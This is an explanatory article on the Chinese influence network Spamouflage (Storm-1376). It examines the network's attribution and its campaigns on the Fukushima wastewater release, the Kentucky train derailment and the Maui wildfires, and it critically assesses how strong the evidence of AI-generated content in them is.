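# Spamouflage (Storm-1376) and AI-generated content on the Fukushima wastewater release and the Kentucky train derailment

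## What Spamouflage is and what Microsoft reported

Spamouflage is a covert propaganda network that uses large numbers of fake accounts on social media, video sites and forums to support the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and attack its critics. It is an influence operation, meaning an organised attempt, often by a state, to shift opinion in another country while hiding who runs it or how its parts work together. Much of what the public knows about the network's use of artificial intelligence in 2023 comes from *Same targets, new playbooks*, published on 4 April 2024 by the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), which tracks state-linked influence operations. Two of the campaigns the report covers concern Japan's release of treated wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant in August 2023 and a train derailment in Kentucky that November.

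### Origins and method

The name comes from Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. Its report *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) described accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that scattered a few political posts among cat videos, TikTok clips and landscape photographs. The spam looked like camouflage for the political posts, so Graphika called the network "Spamouflage Dragon".

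Spamouflage's starting date depends on which activity one counts. *US voters targeted by Chinese influence online, researchers say*, a September 2024 Reuters story by Bing and Paul, puts it at 2017 or earlier. Nimmo and colleagues traced parts of the network to the second half of 2018, when it mainly attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire in New York who criticized the CCP. In June 2019 many of the network's accounts turned on the Hong Kong protesters, and some histories of it begin there. The age of the accounts does not settle the question, because the operators seem to have bought or hijacked many of them.

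One YouTube channel got almost all of its 796,000 views from episodes of *The Good Life*, a 1970s British comedy, and then posted nothing for more than two years. On 9 June 2019 it posted a video urging the people of Hong Kong to support the extradition law that had set off the protests. The video got 45 views. Seven cruder accounts posted the same attack on Guo in late October 2018, but four of them posted only a two-second clip of it, probably because somebody had programmed them badly.

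In 2020 the network widened its range. Nimmo, François and colleagues found in *Spamouflage Goes to America* (2020) that it praised the CCP's response to the coronavirus and, from June, published English-language videos criticizing American policy. Some of these videos appeared less than 36 hours after the official statements they responded to. The wastewater and derailment campaigns continued this practice of exploiting current news.

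Spamouflage depends on volume. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) describes how operators typically used one fake account to post the same article five to ten times over a few days. They did this on many platforms at once, so a single article could appear hundreds of times across Medium, Reddit, YouTube, Quora, Pinterest and smaller sites. Hundreds of accounts also posted identical first-person comments, which occasionally included what looked like a serial number from the list the operator was copying. Posting so widely makes the material hard to remove, since each platform has to act separately. The Meta team doubted that this was the aim, and the operators may simply have had a quota to fill.

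By the time of its April 2024 report, Microsoft had found the network on more than 175 websites and in 58 languages. Eight months earlier, Meta had counted just over 50 platforms and forums. The two companies may have counted different things, so the difference is a poor measure of the network's growth, and neither figure measures how many people read its content.

### The names

Spamouflage has several names because security companies each choose their own for the groups they track. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant call it Dragonbridge, and Graphika lists Empire Dragon as another name. Microsoft, which names groups after weather, called it Storm-1376 in its April 2024 report and later renamed it Taizi Flood. Microsoft uses "Storm" with a four-digit number as a temporary label until it has high confidence about a group's origin or identity, and "Flood" for influence operations.

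Nick Monaco, an MTAC analyst, explained the change in *Gingham Typhoon's Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He said his team had gathered enough data to fill in the "diamond model" of attribution. Analysts of computer intrusions devised this model, which covers the adversary, its capabilities, the infrastructure it uses, its victims, and the links between them. For a propaganda network, these would roughly be the people behind the accounts, their tools and techniques, the accounts and servers they work through, and the people they target.

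Microsoft had a view on who was responsible even while it used the old label. It called Storm-1376 "CCP-linked" in April 2024, and its public list of names shows a country beside some other Storm groups.

### Who runs it

The public case that the Chinese state is behind Spamouflage rests mainly on a Meta investigation and a US criminal complaint, both from 2023.

In August 2023 Meta announced that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts. The company's chief information security officer wrote in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) that Meta could confirm for the first time that all this activity was one operation, and that it had linked the operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement".

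Nimmo and colleagues report that clusters of accounts in many parts of China kept what looked like office hours. They posted in bursts in the mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, paused for lunch and supper, and posted a last burst in the evening. Operators hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers, often in the United States, and posted the same text. This evidence points to an organised workforce with central direction, but it does not by itself identify the employer, since a private contractor's staff would keep much the same hours. A link to the police would identify the employer, but Meta stated that link without describing the evidence for it.

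In April 2023, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers belonged to a Beijing task force, the 912 Special Project Working Group, whose members created thousands of fake personas on Twitter and other sites. Ministry headquarters allegedly chose the topics. The group allegedly had a written guide for new members on creating and maintaining fake accounts, including how to avoid the appearance of "flooding" a platform, and rewarded officers who ran several personas without detection. These remain allegations, and the defendants, who were at large in China, are presumed innocent.

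The complaint does not mention Spamouflage either. *China is using the world's largest known online disinformation operation*, a CNN report by O'Sullivan, Devine and Gordon, cites a Meta spokesperson and private researchers who said the activity in the complaint is part of the network. Graphika's own view has become firmer since 2019, when its researchers judged the operation hasty, unskilled and far less professional than the Chinese state-linked one that the platforms had just taken down. By September 2024 Graphika attributed Spamouflage to Chinese state-linked actors with high confidence, partly based on assessments that other companies had shared with it, so its judgement is not fully independent evidence.

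China denies the charge. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, told O'Sullivan and colleagues that the accusation "has no factual evidence or legal basis" and was politically motivated. The state-run Global Times responded to the April 2024 report with *Microsoft's accusation of China using AI to interfere in foreign elections 'baseless'* (2024), in which Chinese experts objected that Microsoft had offered no solid evidence linking the accounts to the government.

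That objection has some merit if we consider only the April 2024 report, in which Microsoft calls the network CCP-linked without arguing for the link. It has much less merit given the wider record. Meta published the network's posting patterns and a selection of its headlines for other researchers to check, and the prosecutors described internal instructions that they say investigators obtained. The evidence for some form of state direction is strong, and the evidence for the 912 group in particular is good, though part of it is not public.

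### What the April 2024 report contains

The report covers developments from June 2023 onwards, and much of it concerns Chinese and North Korean hacking. Microsoft discusses Spamouflage mainly in a survey of AI material headed "AI surges (but fails to sway)" and in four case studies of campaigns that reacted to events.

The survey uses "AI content" as shorthand for both AI-generated and AI-enhanced media. A generative model makes the whole of an AI-generated image, voice or video. AI-enhanced media start from something real or hand-made, which somebody then alters with a model. Microsoft gives examples of four kinds:

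- **Audio.** On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Spamouflage posted recordings in which a probably synthetic voice of the businessman Terry Gou endorsed a candidate.
- **News anchors.** Artificial presenters read out messages about Taiwanese officials and about unrest in Myanmar, for which some of the videos blamed the United States and India.
- **Altered video.** A campaign aimed at Canadian members of parliament used the likeness of a Chinese dissident living in Canada, who appeared to make inflammatory remarks about the country's government.
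- **Memes.** A series in December 2023 counted down the days to the removal of Taiwan's ruling party and accused its candidate, William Lai, of embezzlement. The captions used the simplified characters of mainland China, which Taiwan does not use.

Only the Canadian videos carry the label "AI-enhanced". MTAC explained why the distinction matters in Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (17 April 2024). It found that wholly synthetic videos of famous leaders seldom convince anyone and that viewers debunk them quickly. It also found that audiences more readily believe a mixture, such as a little generated audio over authentic footage, which is cheaper and simpler to make. A post that Microsoft files under "AI content" could be entirely machine-generated or an ordinary picture with a small alteration, so the label alone gives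 little idea of how persuasive it was.

Microsoft identified CapCut as the tool used to make the anchors. CapCut is a video editor from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Monaco advised against inferring government involvement from that choice, saying that "propagandists are pragmatists" and that CapCut was probably just available.

The four case studies cover the August 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, the Fukushima wastewater release, the protests in South Korea against that release, and the Kentucky derailment. Microsoft presents them as examples of how the network's reactive campaigns had changed since the company's previous report in September 2023. The changes it names are AI-generated photographs, more conspiracy material (particularly against the American government), and content made for new audiences such as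 South Koreans, so a campaign could be included without using AI.

The evidence of AI use is uneven. Microsoft states that the network used AI-generated images of the Hawaiian fires, but says only that content in the wastewater campaign "bears the hallmarks of AI generation". The passages on South Korea and Kentucky do not mention AI, but Microsoft's announcement of the same day, *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*, lists the derailment among the subjects of Chinese AI-generated content.

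### What was new

Spamouflage had used AI for years by then. In 2020 Nimmo and colleagues at Graphika found clusters of its accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, which other operations had already used. The artificial news anchors also predate the April 2024 report by more than a year. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, described two videos from late 2022 in which two such anchors, a man and a woman, presented the news for Wolf News, a probably fictitious outlet. One video accused the American government of empty rhetoric on gun violence, and the other praised cooperation between China and the United States.

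Graphika's analysts first took the presenters for paid actors. A reverse image search then found the same two faces in unrelated advertisements. In one, for a freight broker, the man introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and explained that he was an avatar. Both faces were in the catalogue of Synthesia, a British company that sold AI video subscriptions from $30 a month. This evidence is unusually firm because it identifies the product and the stock characters, which analysts cannot do from the look of an image. Graphika had not seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people before. None of the Wolf News videos it found had more than 300 views.

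Chinese operations were also using AI-generated images before Microsoft's April 2024 report. Microsoft's previous report, *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (September 2023), dated their use by suspected Chinese accounts to about March 2023 and reproduced one example, a Statue of Liberty with too many fingers on her torch hand.

In its April 2024 report, Microsoft wrote that Taiwan was the first case it had seen of a state actor using AI content to try to influence a foreign election. This claim is limited to elections and to what Microsoft itself had seen, so it does not cover Fukushima or Kentucky. Outside elections, Microsoft reported that Chinese operators used AI content more often and in greater volume as 2023 went on, and that Spamouflage had begun using AI-generated photographs in its campaigns about breaking news.

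## The campaign against the Fukushima wastewater release

Japan began releasing treated wastewater from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant into the Pacific on 24 August 2023. Spamouflage attacked the release in many languages, while Chinese state media and diplomats openly ran a much larger campaign. Both campaigns could draw on real opposition in several countries.

### The release and the reaction to it

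An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in March 2011, and several reactor cores melted down. Cooling the melted fuel makes about 60 tons of water radioactive each day. According to Japan Today's *170,000 tons of Fukushima plant treated water released in 3 years*, the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), purifies this water and dilutes it with seawater to below one-fortieth of the concentration that Japanese safety standards permit. TEPCO then releases it a kilometre offshore in batches of about 7,800 tons.

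Purification cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that also occurs naturally in trace amounts. Other nuclear plants discharge it too. The annual amount planned for Fukushima was half of what China's Fuqing plant discharged in 2020 and about a tenth of what Canada's Darlington plant discharged in 2018, according to *Japan targeted by Chinese propaganda and covert online campaign* (2023), a Strategist article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

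The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, judged that the discharge would have a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment. By August 2026 TEPCO had released 172,700 tons of wastewater, and monitoring by the IAEA, TEPCO and the Japanese government had found no abnormal tritium levels in nearby waters or seafood, which is consistent with that judgement. The 25th release began on 26 October 2026.

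China banned all Japanese seafood on the day the releases started. In June 2025 it said it would lift the ban for all but ten prefectures, but in practice it still blocks the imports because of a separate dispute over remarks by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. In November 2025 she suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a crisis over Taiwan. Johnson and Yoshida (2026), in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*, list a reimposed seafood ban among Beijing's responses and see little sign of the dispute ending.

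Some opposition to the release was independent of Beijing. Japan's national fisheries federation objected that fishermen and the public had not accepted the plan. The federation repeated the objection in August 2026, according to *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua has an obvious interest in the story, but Japanese coverage also records the fishing industry's opposition. People in South Korea, Fiji and other Pacific islands also voiced concern, and the head of the Pacific Islands Forum suggested that Japan consider alternatives.

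### What Spamouflage posted

Covert accounts were posting about the wastewater well before the release. ASPI found at least 33 inauthentic accounts on Twitter that had posted more than 600 tweets against the plan, the earliest in April 2022. The accounts posed as Western women or used anime pictures. One professed sympathy for the victims of the "Hiroshima nuclear accident", apparently confusing Fukushima with Hiroshima.

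Another account, "EcoSupport Ltd.", copied the identity of a British ecological consultancy. It gained more than 5,000 followers on 5 June 2023, although none of its tweets had drawn more than ten engagements. All the new followers the researchers sampled promoted cryptocurrencies, so the follower count was a poor measure of how many people were reading.

ASPI linked these accounts to earlier covert Chinese operations without naming Spamouflage. The accounts posted nearly 90% of the tweets during Beijing business hours, and some had attacked Guo Wengui, who was also Spamouflage's main early target. This makes it plausible that Spamouflage ran the accounts, though other Chinese networks could have the same targets and working hours.

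Microsoft says Spamouflage ran a large-scale, aggressive campaign after the release began. The network posted in Japanese, Korean, English and other languages, casting doubt on the IAEA's assessment. Some posts accused the United States of deliberately poisoning other countries to maintain "water hegemony". Microsoft quotes only that phrase and does not explain how a Japanese discharge would serve American interests. It also does not say how many posts the campaign made.

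In *Japanese Wastewater Release* (2024), Alliance4Europe, a group that works against disinformation in Europe, describes a network that published the same text, or excerpts from it, on various forums and smaller platforms, including Tumblr. Anonymous Twitter accounts then posted a link to one of the Tumblr posts and nothing else. Alliance4Europe judged that this was "likely" Spamouflage, and the method closely resembles the one Meta described in 2023. The operators lose little if an account that has posted only once is removed, but such an account also has no followers to see the link.

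The South Korean part of the campaign was tailored more closely to its audience. Microsoft counted hundreds of posts in Korean on several sites, including the social network Kakao Story and the blogging platforms Tistory and Velog. Velog, however, mainly serves software developers. The one Tistory blog that Microsoft cites has an address made of random letters. Microsoft's examples from Tistory include a four-panel comic strip about pollution and sea life, which it does not describe as AI-generated.

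These posts amplified real protests and real statements by Lee Jae-myung, then leader of the opposition Minjoo Party. Lee had called the release "contaminated water terror" and compared it to a second Pacific War. He accused the South Korean government of being Japan's accomplice and went on a 24-day hunger strike. The posts were deceptive because they hid who was behind them. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that Lee was involved.

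Covert networks other than Spamouflage also tried to influence South Korean opinion. Alliance4Europe found that a group of Facebook pages called War of Somethings, probably part of a Chinese operation, also promoted a South Korean demonstration against the release. In November 2023, South Korea's intelligence service exposed a set of websites spreading pro-Beijing propaganda and attributed the sites to two Chinese public relations companies. Microsoft treats those sites as separate from Spamouflage.

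Microsoft also found that Spamouflage accounts and influencers affiliated with Chinese state media had uploaded the same three videos criticizing the release. It wrote that such matches, which became more common during 2023, "may indicate messaging coordination or direction". Spamouflage may also have copied the videos, since it often recycled other people's material, and Microsoft does not say who uploaded them first.

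Shared wording is even weaker evidence of coordination, because two accounts can use the same official term without any contact between their operators. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, the MTAC analyst Nick Monaco described the Chinese party practice of *tifa*, in which everyone from the top down repeats the approved wording for an event. State media call the wastewater "nuclear-contaminated", and People's Daily Online still used the term in *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026).

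### How strong the evidence of AI is

Microsoft's case for AI use in this campaign consists of one captioned picture and one sentence stating that campaign content "bears the hallmarks of AI generation". Microsoft does not name a tool, describe a test, estimate what share of the posts was AI-generated, or say whether it means images, text or both.

"Hallmarks" probably refers to signs that an experienced analyst recognizes, such as malformed hands or a familiar style. Such a judgement may well be right, since MTAC sees a great deal of this material, but outsiders cannot check it. Monaco said on the podcast that his team had used in-house tools and other techniques on the images of the Hawaiian fires, but he mentioned no equivalent for the wastewater campaign. He also said that the network's command of languages had improved slightly, likely because of generative AI. Some of the text may therefore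 have been machine-written too.

The picture in Microsoft's report has three panels. In the caption, Microsoft attributes "AI-generated memes and images" to covert Chinese assets on the left and to Chinese government officials in the centre. The right-hand panel shows a post by an influencer affiliated with state media. The caption does not name Spamouflage, but the picture illustrates the Spamouflage case study, which suggests that the covert assets belonged to that network. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft describes other covert accounts that posed as Americans, occasionally commented on Fukushima and sometimes used AI-enhanced visuals. Monaco said that those accounts belonged to a separate network.

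The centre panel is the well-known one because it shows Godzilla. Microsoft's image description on the web version lists a satirical drawing, a still from a Godzilla video and a social media post, in that order. Read with the caption, that order attributes the Godzilla still to the government officials. AFP's *Fukushima wastewater release spawns misinformation* (2023) also attributes Godzilla imagery to overt sources, reporting that Chinese state media had circulated AI-generated images of a nuclear-powered Godzilla rising from the sea. The two descriptions may not concern the same image, but neither links Godzilla to Spamouflage.

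Later accounts blurred this distinction. The podcast's host attributed the Godzilla picture to "the same actor", meaning Spamouflage, and Monaco did not correct her. Infosecurity Magazine's *China Using AI-Generated Content to Sow Division in US, Microsoft Finds* states as fact that Spamouflage's campaigns used AI-generated memes and images against the Japanese government. That is probably true of at least some posts, but Microsoft's wording does not establish it.

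Better-documented AI images of the wastewater exist, but none has been traced to Spamouflage. Alliance4Europe found an AI-generated video calling on Japan to act responsibly. It came from "Miss Wow Tech", a journalist at the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN whose technology channels did not disclose her connection to the state.

Other images came from ordinary users. HKBU Fact Check's *AI-generated photos of ‘giant marine creatures’ falsely linked to Fukushima’s wastewater discharge* (2023) examined five photographs of people posing with enormous sea animals. Chinese captions on Facebook presented the animals as mutants produced by the wastewater. The Hong Kong Baptist University fact-checkers noticed a two-headed person and several unnatural hands. They ran the photographs through Hive Moderation, an automated detector, which rated them 99.9% likely to be AI-generated and pointed to Midjourney,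 a commercial image generator.

A detector can be wrong, but the fact-checkers also found an earlier post of the images on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Its author had tagged it "AI Drawing" and was celebrating the return of the fishing season in Shanwei, in southern China. When readers connected the creatures with Japan, the author apologized and repeated that the images were AI-generated. The images became misinformation when other people reposted them with new captions. The fact-checkers did not link any of the accounts to Spamouflage or the Chinese state.

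*Framing the Fallout*, a 2025 conference paper by Xiang, examined three AI images about the wastewater posted on the same platform. They showed a man beside a huge fish, dead fish in a dirty river near a factory, and a woman holding a giant sea creature. Xiang argues that the images cast Japan as an aggressor and so fit the nationalist message of Chinese state propaganda. To study how the images worked, Xiang used a Midjourney function that suggests a prompt for a given image. The suggested prompts included words such as "apocalyptic" and "dystopian".

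The analysis is useful for understanding what the images conveyed, but it is weak evidence of what their makers intended, because Midjourney's suggestions are guesses that may differ greatly from what the makers typed. Xiang chose the three images for their high engagement, so they cannot represent typical posts. The search terms included "AI", which suggests that some of the posts disclosed that the images were AI-generated. Xiang does not connect the three accounts to Spamouflage.

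By late August 2023, AI images of the wastewater were circulating freely, and Spamouflage often reused material it found. This matters for interpreting Microsoft's sentence, because an AI image in a Spamouflage post would not show that its operators had generated it.

### Covert and overt activity compared

The overt campaign was far more visible. Between January and August 2023, the state-run Global Times published about 126 English articles on the release, and the People's Daily published around 74 in English and 60 in Japanese. These counts come from *Coordinated Chinese campaign targets Japan’s release of treated nuclear wastewater*, Hariharan's analysis for the technology company Logically. Hariharan also found at least 22 paid advertisements that Chinese state media ran on Meta's platforms without a disclaimer. The advertisements warned of the release's risks in languages including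 English, German, Portuguese and Khmer.

The 33 accounts that ASPI found posted more than 600 tweets in a little over a year, while Chinese diplomats and state media tweeted about the subject just over 300 times in the first five months of 2023. But the state outlets had established audiences and could buy advertising.

Some state activity fell between the two categories. The state broadcaster CGTN advertised payment for videos about how the discharge affected people's lives. It used a project that Alliance4Europe classes as covert because the project did not present itself as part of CGTN. Alliance4Europe thinks the offer probably produced at least four videos.

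Much of the most popular false material did not involve AI. One graphic supposedly showed the wastewater contaminating most of the Pacific within 57 days. AFP's fact-checkers traced it to a 2012 study that simulated the spread of caesium from the original accident. The study's lead author told AFP that the model was not made for long-term releases. The state broadcasters CCTV and CGTN used the graphic. Another supposed map of radiation was a US government graphic of wave heights in the 2011 tsunami.

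False posts about the release also used old footage. Video of dead fish "around Fukushima" showed sardines that had washed up on the opposite coast of Japan in February. Footage of black sludge, which one Weibo user presented as the wastewater, came from Acapulco, Mexico, and AFP had already debunked it in 2020. Taiwan FactCheck Center found that false images from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Douyin also reached Taiwanese users on Facebook and LINE. The accompanying posts there played on worries about food safety and accused Taiwan's government of being soft on Japan.

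The table sets some of the available figures side by side.

| Material | Who posted it | AI-generated? | Recorded audience or engagement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 600 tweets against the release | At least 33 inauthentic accounts | Not reported | "Minimal engagement" | The Strategist |
| Weibo hashtag announcing the start of the discharge | Not reported | Not reported | 2.4 billion reads | Hariharan |
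| Weibo hashtag associated with the caesium graphic | Social media users; state media also used the graphic | No | 700 million views | AFP |
| Tsunami map presented as radiation | A Chinese businessman on X | No | More than 800,000 views | AFP |
| Video of dead sardines | A YouTube user | No | More than 150,000 views | AFP |
| Photographs of giant sea creatures | A Facebook user | Yes | 401 reactions, 149 comments, 129 shares | HKBU Fact Check |
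| Three images of fish and sea creatures | Three Xiaohongshu accounts | Yes | 11,226 likes and 3,047 comments in total | Xiang |

None of the large figures measures Spamouflage's reach. The largest, 2.4 billion reads, is for a news headline used as a hashtag on Weibo, a mainly domestic Chinese platform. It exceeds China's population, so it must include many repeat views. Adding the figures together would be meaningless because some count views, which may last a second, and others count comments, which take some effort. Covert accounts may have helped spread some of the recycled graphics, but neither AFP nor Hariharan presents evidence that they did.

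Stronger claims about harm have the same problem. DFRLab's *Japan's technology paradox* (2025) refers to the coordinated campaign that Microsoft documented and says it probably contributed to anti-Japanese violence in China, including the fatal stabbing of a Japanese child in Shenzhen in September 2024. This is possible if "the campaign" includes years of hostile coverage in Chinese state media. It is much harder to believe if the term covers only Spamouflage's own posts, which Microsoft says appeared in languages including Japanese, Korean and English and were meant to stoke discord abroad.

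Existing anger about the release makes the covert campaign's contribution even harder to isolate. Monaco said on the podcast that there was "genuine outrage" among individuals and grassroots organisations, which made the issue close to ideal for influence operations. He said the operators amplified the discord and then added their own covert and overt messages. A South Korean who shared a picture of a protest in 2023 may have seen it in a Spamouflage post or may just as easily have been at the protest.

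China has since relied more on open messaging. ASPI and Japan Nexus Intelligence, a Japanese research company, studied Chinese messaging against Japan in 2025. The Strategist's *Normalising disinformation* (2025) reports that Beijing increasingly used state media and diplomatic accounts, whereas earlier campaigns had relied heavily on covert networks. The researchers say this is because official channels give the messages greater scale and legitimacy.

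## The campaign about the Kentucky train derailment

Three months after the wastewater release began, a freight train derailed in rural Kentucky, and Spamouflage suggested that the US government had caused it. There is little public evidence that this campaign used AI-generated content, although it is often cited as an example of AI-generated propaganda. The evidence of AI use is much stronger for the network's earlier campaign about the Hawaii wildfires, which told a similar story.

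### The derailment and its cause

On 22 November 2023, the day before Thanksgiving, 16 cars of a CSX train derailed north of Livingston, a town of about 200 people in Rockcastle County. Two carried molten sulfur, which spilled and caught fire. Burning sulfur gives off sulfur dioxide, which can cause breathing problems, so the authorities urged residents to leave. Kentucky's governor declared an emergency, Parate and Verma (2023) reported for Reuters in *CSX says failed wheel bearing caused train derailment in Kentucky*. Crews put the fire out around noon on Thanksgiving Day, and residents could go home late that afternoon.

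On 26 November CSX (2023) announced that a failed wheel bearing on one of the cars had caused the derailment. Bearings heat up as they fail, so railroads place detectors beside the track to measure their temperature. According to the company's explanation in Newsday (2023), the crew got no warning because an alarm sounds only if a bearing is at least 170°F (about 94°C) hotter than the surrounding air, and this one was still below that level when it passed the last detector. The train then travelled about 21 miles and derailed two miles short of the next one. CSX's detectors are 14.9 miles apart on average, but the gaps can be longer on less-travelled lines such as this one.

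This explanation came from a company with a stake in the answer. The Federal Railroad Administration was still investigating and said it did not usually release preliminary findings. On 29 November a law firm sued CSX in federal court on behalf of residents, alleging that the company's negligence caused the accident, according to the Associated Press (2023). People therefore had grounds to question the railroad's maintenance and the spacing of its detectors, but nothing in the explanation or the lawsuit pointed to a government plot.

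Americans had already heard such suspicions about the derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, where a Norfolk Southern train carrying hazardous chemicals came off the tracks and burned on 3 February 2023. Federal investigators eventually blamed a defective wheel bearing there too (NTSB, *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*, 2024). Long before that finding, a Facebook user listed several derailments and wrote, "This is no coincidence." Two weeks after the accident, a spokesperson for the investigators told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that there were no signs of sabotage. Such rumours made it easier to present another derailment as suspicious, although Microsoft does not say whether Spamouflage drew on them.

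### What Spamouflage posted

According to Microsoft, the campaign began about a week after the Kentucky derailment. By then, CSX's explanation had been public for roughly three days. In 2020, the network's fastest videos had appeared less than a week after the events they covered.

Spamouflage publicized the accident, spread conspiracy theories about the US government and played up political divisions among American voters. It urged people to consider whether the government might have caused the derailment and was "deliberately hiding something". Some posts compared the accident to alleged cover-ups of the 9/11 attacks and Pearl Harbor. People who believe in those cover-ups typically think American officials knew of the attacks in advance, or even arranged them, and then hid the truth.

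The comparison is absurd in scale, since the attacks killed thousands of people and led to wars, but it encourages readers who already distrust the official history to see the derailment as another cover-up. Asking whether the government is hiding something requires no evidence, and an official denial can look like part of the cover-up.

Microsoft cites one post for the quoted phrase and another for the comparisons. The citation for the phrase gives only the address of an archived web page, with no author, title or platform. The other post is an article on Matters.town, a blogging platform whose users write mainly in Chinese. The article's address contains the English words "train derailment America's environmental conspiracy" and the user name "ribeirolenore19". The article existed by 27 February 2024, when somebody archived it.

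An English title on a mainly Chinese-language platform is an odd way to reach American voters, but it fits the network's habit of posting on many platforms. Two citations are too few to show how large the campaign was. Microsoft does not say how many posts, accounts, platforms or languages it involved, or which political divisions the posts exploited.

### The Hawaiian wildfires

Spamouflage also exploited a much larger disaster, the August 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui. The fires killed at least 97 people, according to VOA's *China Boosts Anti-US Conspiracy Theory About Maui Fire* (2023). The network blamed them on a secret American "weather weapon".

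The cybersecurity company Recorded Future published the first public account of the campaign, *Converging Narratives on Hawaii Wildfires Advance Different Influencers’ Objectives* (2023), on 30 August. The company found inauthentic accounts on dozens of platforms posting identical text in more than 25 languages. According to the posts, a scientist who had defected from the US military revealed the weapon to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The military had supposedly tested it on Hawaii and wanted the land there to expand a base.

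Few of these claims were original. Rumours of an American weather weapon had circulated on Chinese social media in 2021, after a typhoon caused deadly floods in Henan province. American extremists were already claiming that an energy weapon had started the Maui fires. They and the Chinese accounts shared the same video, which supposedly showed a laser destroying buildings but actually showed a transformer exploding in Chile. Recorded Future judged that the two groups were probably reinforcing each other's claims.

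The story also contained a careless error. VOA found an article on the Chinese site Sohu, published 16 days after the fires broke out, claiming that MI6 had identified the culprit after "months of investigation".

Several organisations examined the campaign, and their figures often get mixed up. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found at least 85 accounts and blogs posting in 15 languages. Microsoft separately found posts in at least 31 languages, and Monaco later spoke of tens of thousands of messages on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese operatives use AI to spread conspiratorial narratives about Hawaii wildfires* combines NewsGuard's figure with Microsoft's findings and credits Microsoft with discovering the campaign, although Recorded Future had reported it first. The figures do not conflict, because each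 organisation counted what it had found and none claimed a complete count.

The attribution for the Maui campaign is stronger than for Kentucky because it does not depend on Microsoft alone. NewsGuard noticed that the first Chinese-language posts appeared at least two days before those in other languages, some of which read like translations from Chinese. This suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, but NewsGuard could not confirm that they took orders from the government. Meta then confirmed that the accounts NewsGuard shared with it belonged to Spamouflage, according to Gizmodo's *Salacious Chinese Disinformation Campaign Blames Maui Fires on Deadly American ‘Weather Weapon’*. China's foreign ministry said the accusation that Chinese media and social media users had spread disinformation was "completely unfounded".

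The derailment in Livingston, Kentucky, like the Maui fires, had little to do with China's usual concerns. In *China Sows Disinformation About Hawaii Fires Using New Techniques* (Sanger and Myers, 2023), Brian Liston, a researcher at Recorded Future, said that amplifying conspiracy theories unrelated to interests such as Taiwan was a new direction for China. The Kentucky campaign took the same approach. Both campaigns seem to have aimed to make the American government look dangerous to its own citizens, whether or not this improved China's image.

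### How Microsoft identified the Hawaiian images

Microsoft found that many of the posts about Hawaii carried AI-generated images of burning coastal roads and houses. The images appeared on several platforms, including in a Dutch-language post on Reddit. Monaco said his team used in-house tools because the images looked very real to the naked eye.

Microsoft also looked for the pictures elsewhere online and found, in a passage quoted by Sanger and Myers, that they "appear to be exclusively used" by accounts in the campaign. Genuine photographs of such dramatic fires would probably have appeared in news coverage or on a resident's account, so the failure to find these pictures elsewhere supports the judgement that they were synthetic. It also suggests that the operators made the images or had them made, whereas the AI pictures of sea creatures in the wastewater case circulated among ordinary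 users. Neither inference is certain, since no search covers the whole internet.

The April 2024 report reproduces some of the fire pictures with the word "fake" stamped across them. Outsiders can see what Microsoft was describing, but they cannot repeat its analysis because Monaco did not describe the tools. Microsoft's evidence is good by the standards of the field because it includes a definite claim, examples, a search for other uses of the pictures and at least a general account of the method.

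### Whether the Kentucky posts used AI

The April 2024 report's passage on the Kentucky derailment includes no picture and does not mention AI, so the claim that AI played a part is based on the company's announcement of the report.

Microsoft lists the derailment among the topics on which the use of Chinese AI-generated content had increased, along with the Maui fires, the Japanese wastewater, drug use, immigration and racial tensions. Later in the same text, under a heading about AI in influence campaigns, Microsoft describes the derailment posts again but does not mention any AI-generated material in them.

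A picture labelled "A Storm-1376 post" appears just above that description. Microsoft does not say that the post is about the derailment, and the list below the picture also covers the wastewater campaign. Nor does Microsoft call the post AI-generated, although it labels the next picture "AI-generated memes".

Press coverage made the claim more specific. CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* reported that Microsoft had observed "AI-manipulated imagery" about both the Kentucky derailment and the Maui fires. The only images it described, of burning coastal roads and houses, were about the Maui fires. CyberScoop was reporting on Microsoft's research, so its article is not independent evidence that AI images of the derailment existed.

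The most likely explanation is that the announcement condensed the report too much. Its list of AI topics seems to combine several operations. In the report, a separate network that posed as American voters posted about drug use, immigration and racial tensions. Microsoft also introduces its four Spamouflage case studies with a general remark about AI-generated photographs, which someone summarizing the report could easily have assumed applied to all four.

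The announcement may also be right, and the report may simply have left out a detail. Recorded Future left out such a detail when it described the Hawaii campaign at length without mentioning AI images. But AI was one of the main subjects of Microsoft's report, and Microsoft noted its use in the Hawaii and Fukushima case studies, one page before the passage on Kentucky. The lack of any mention of AI in that passage therefore carries more weight than Recorded Future's omission.

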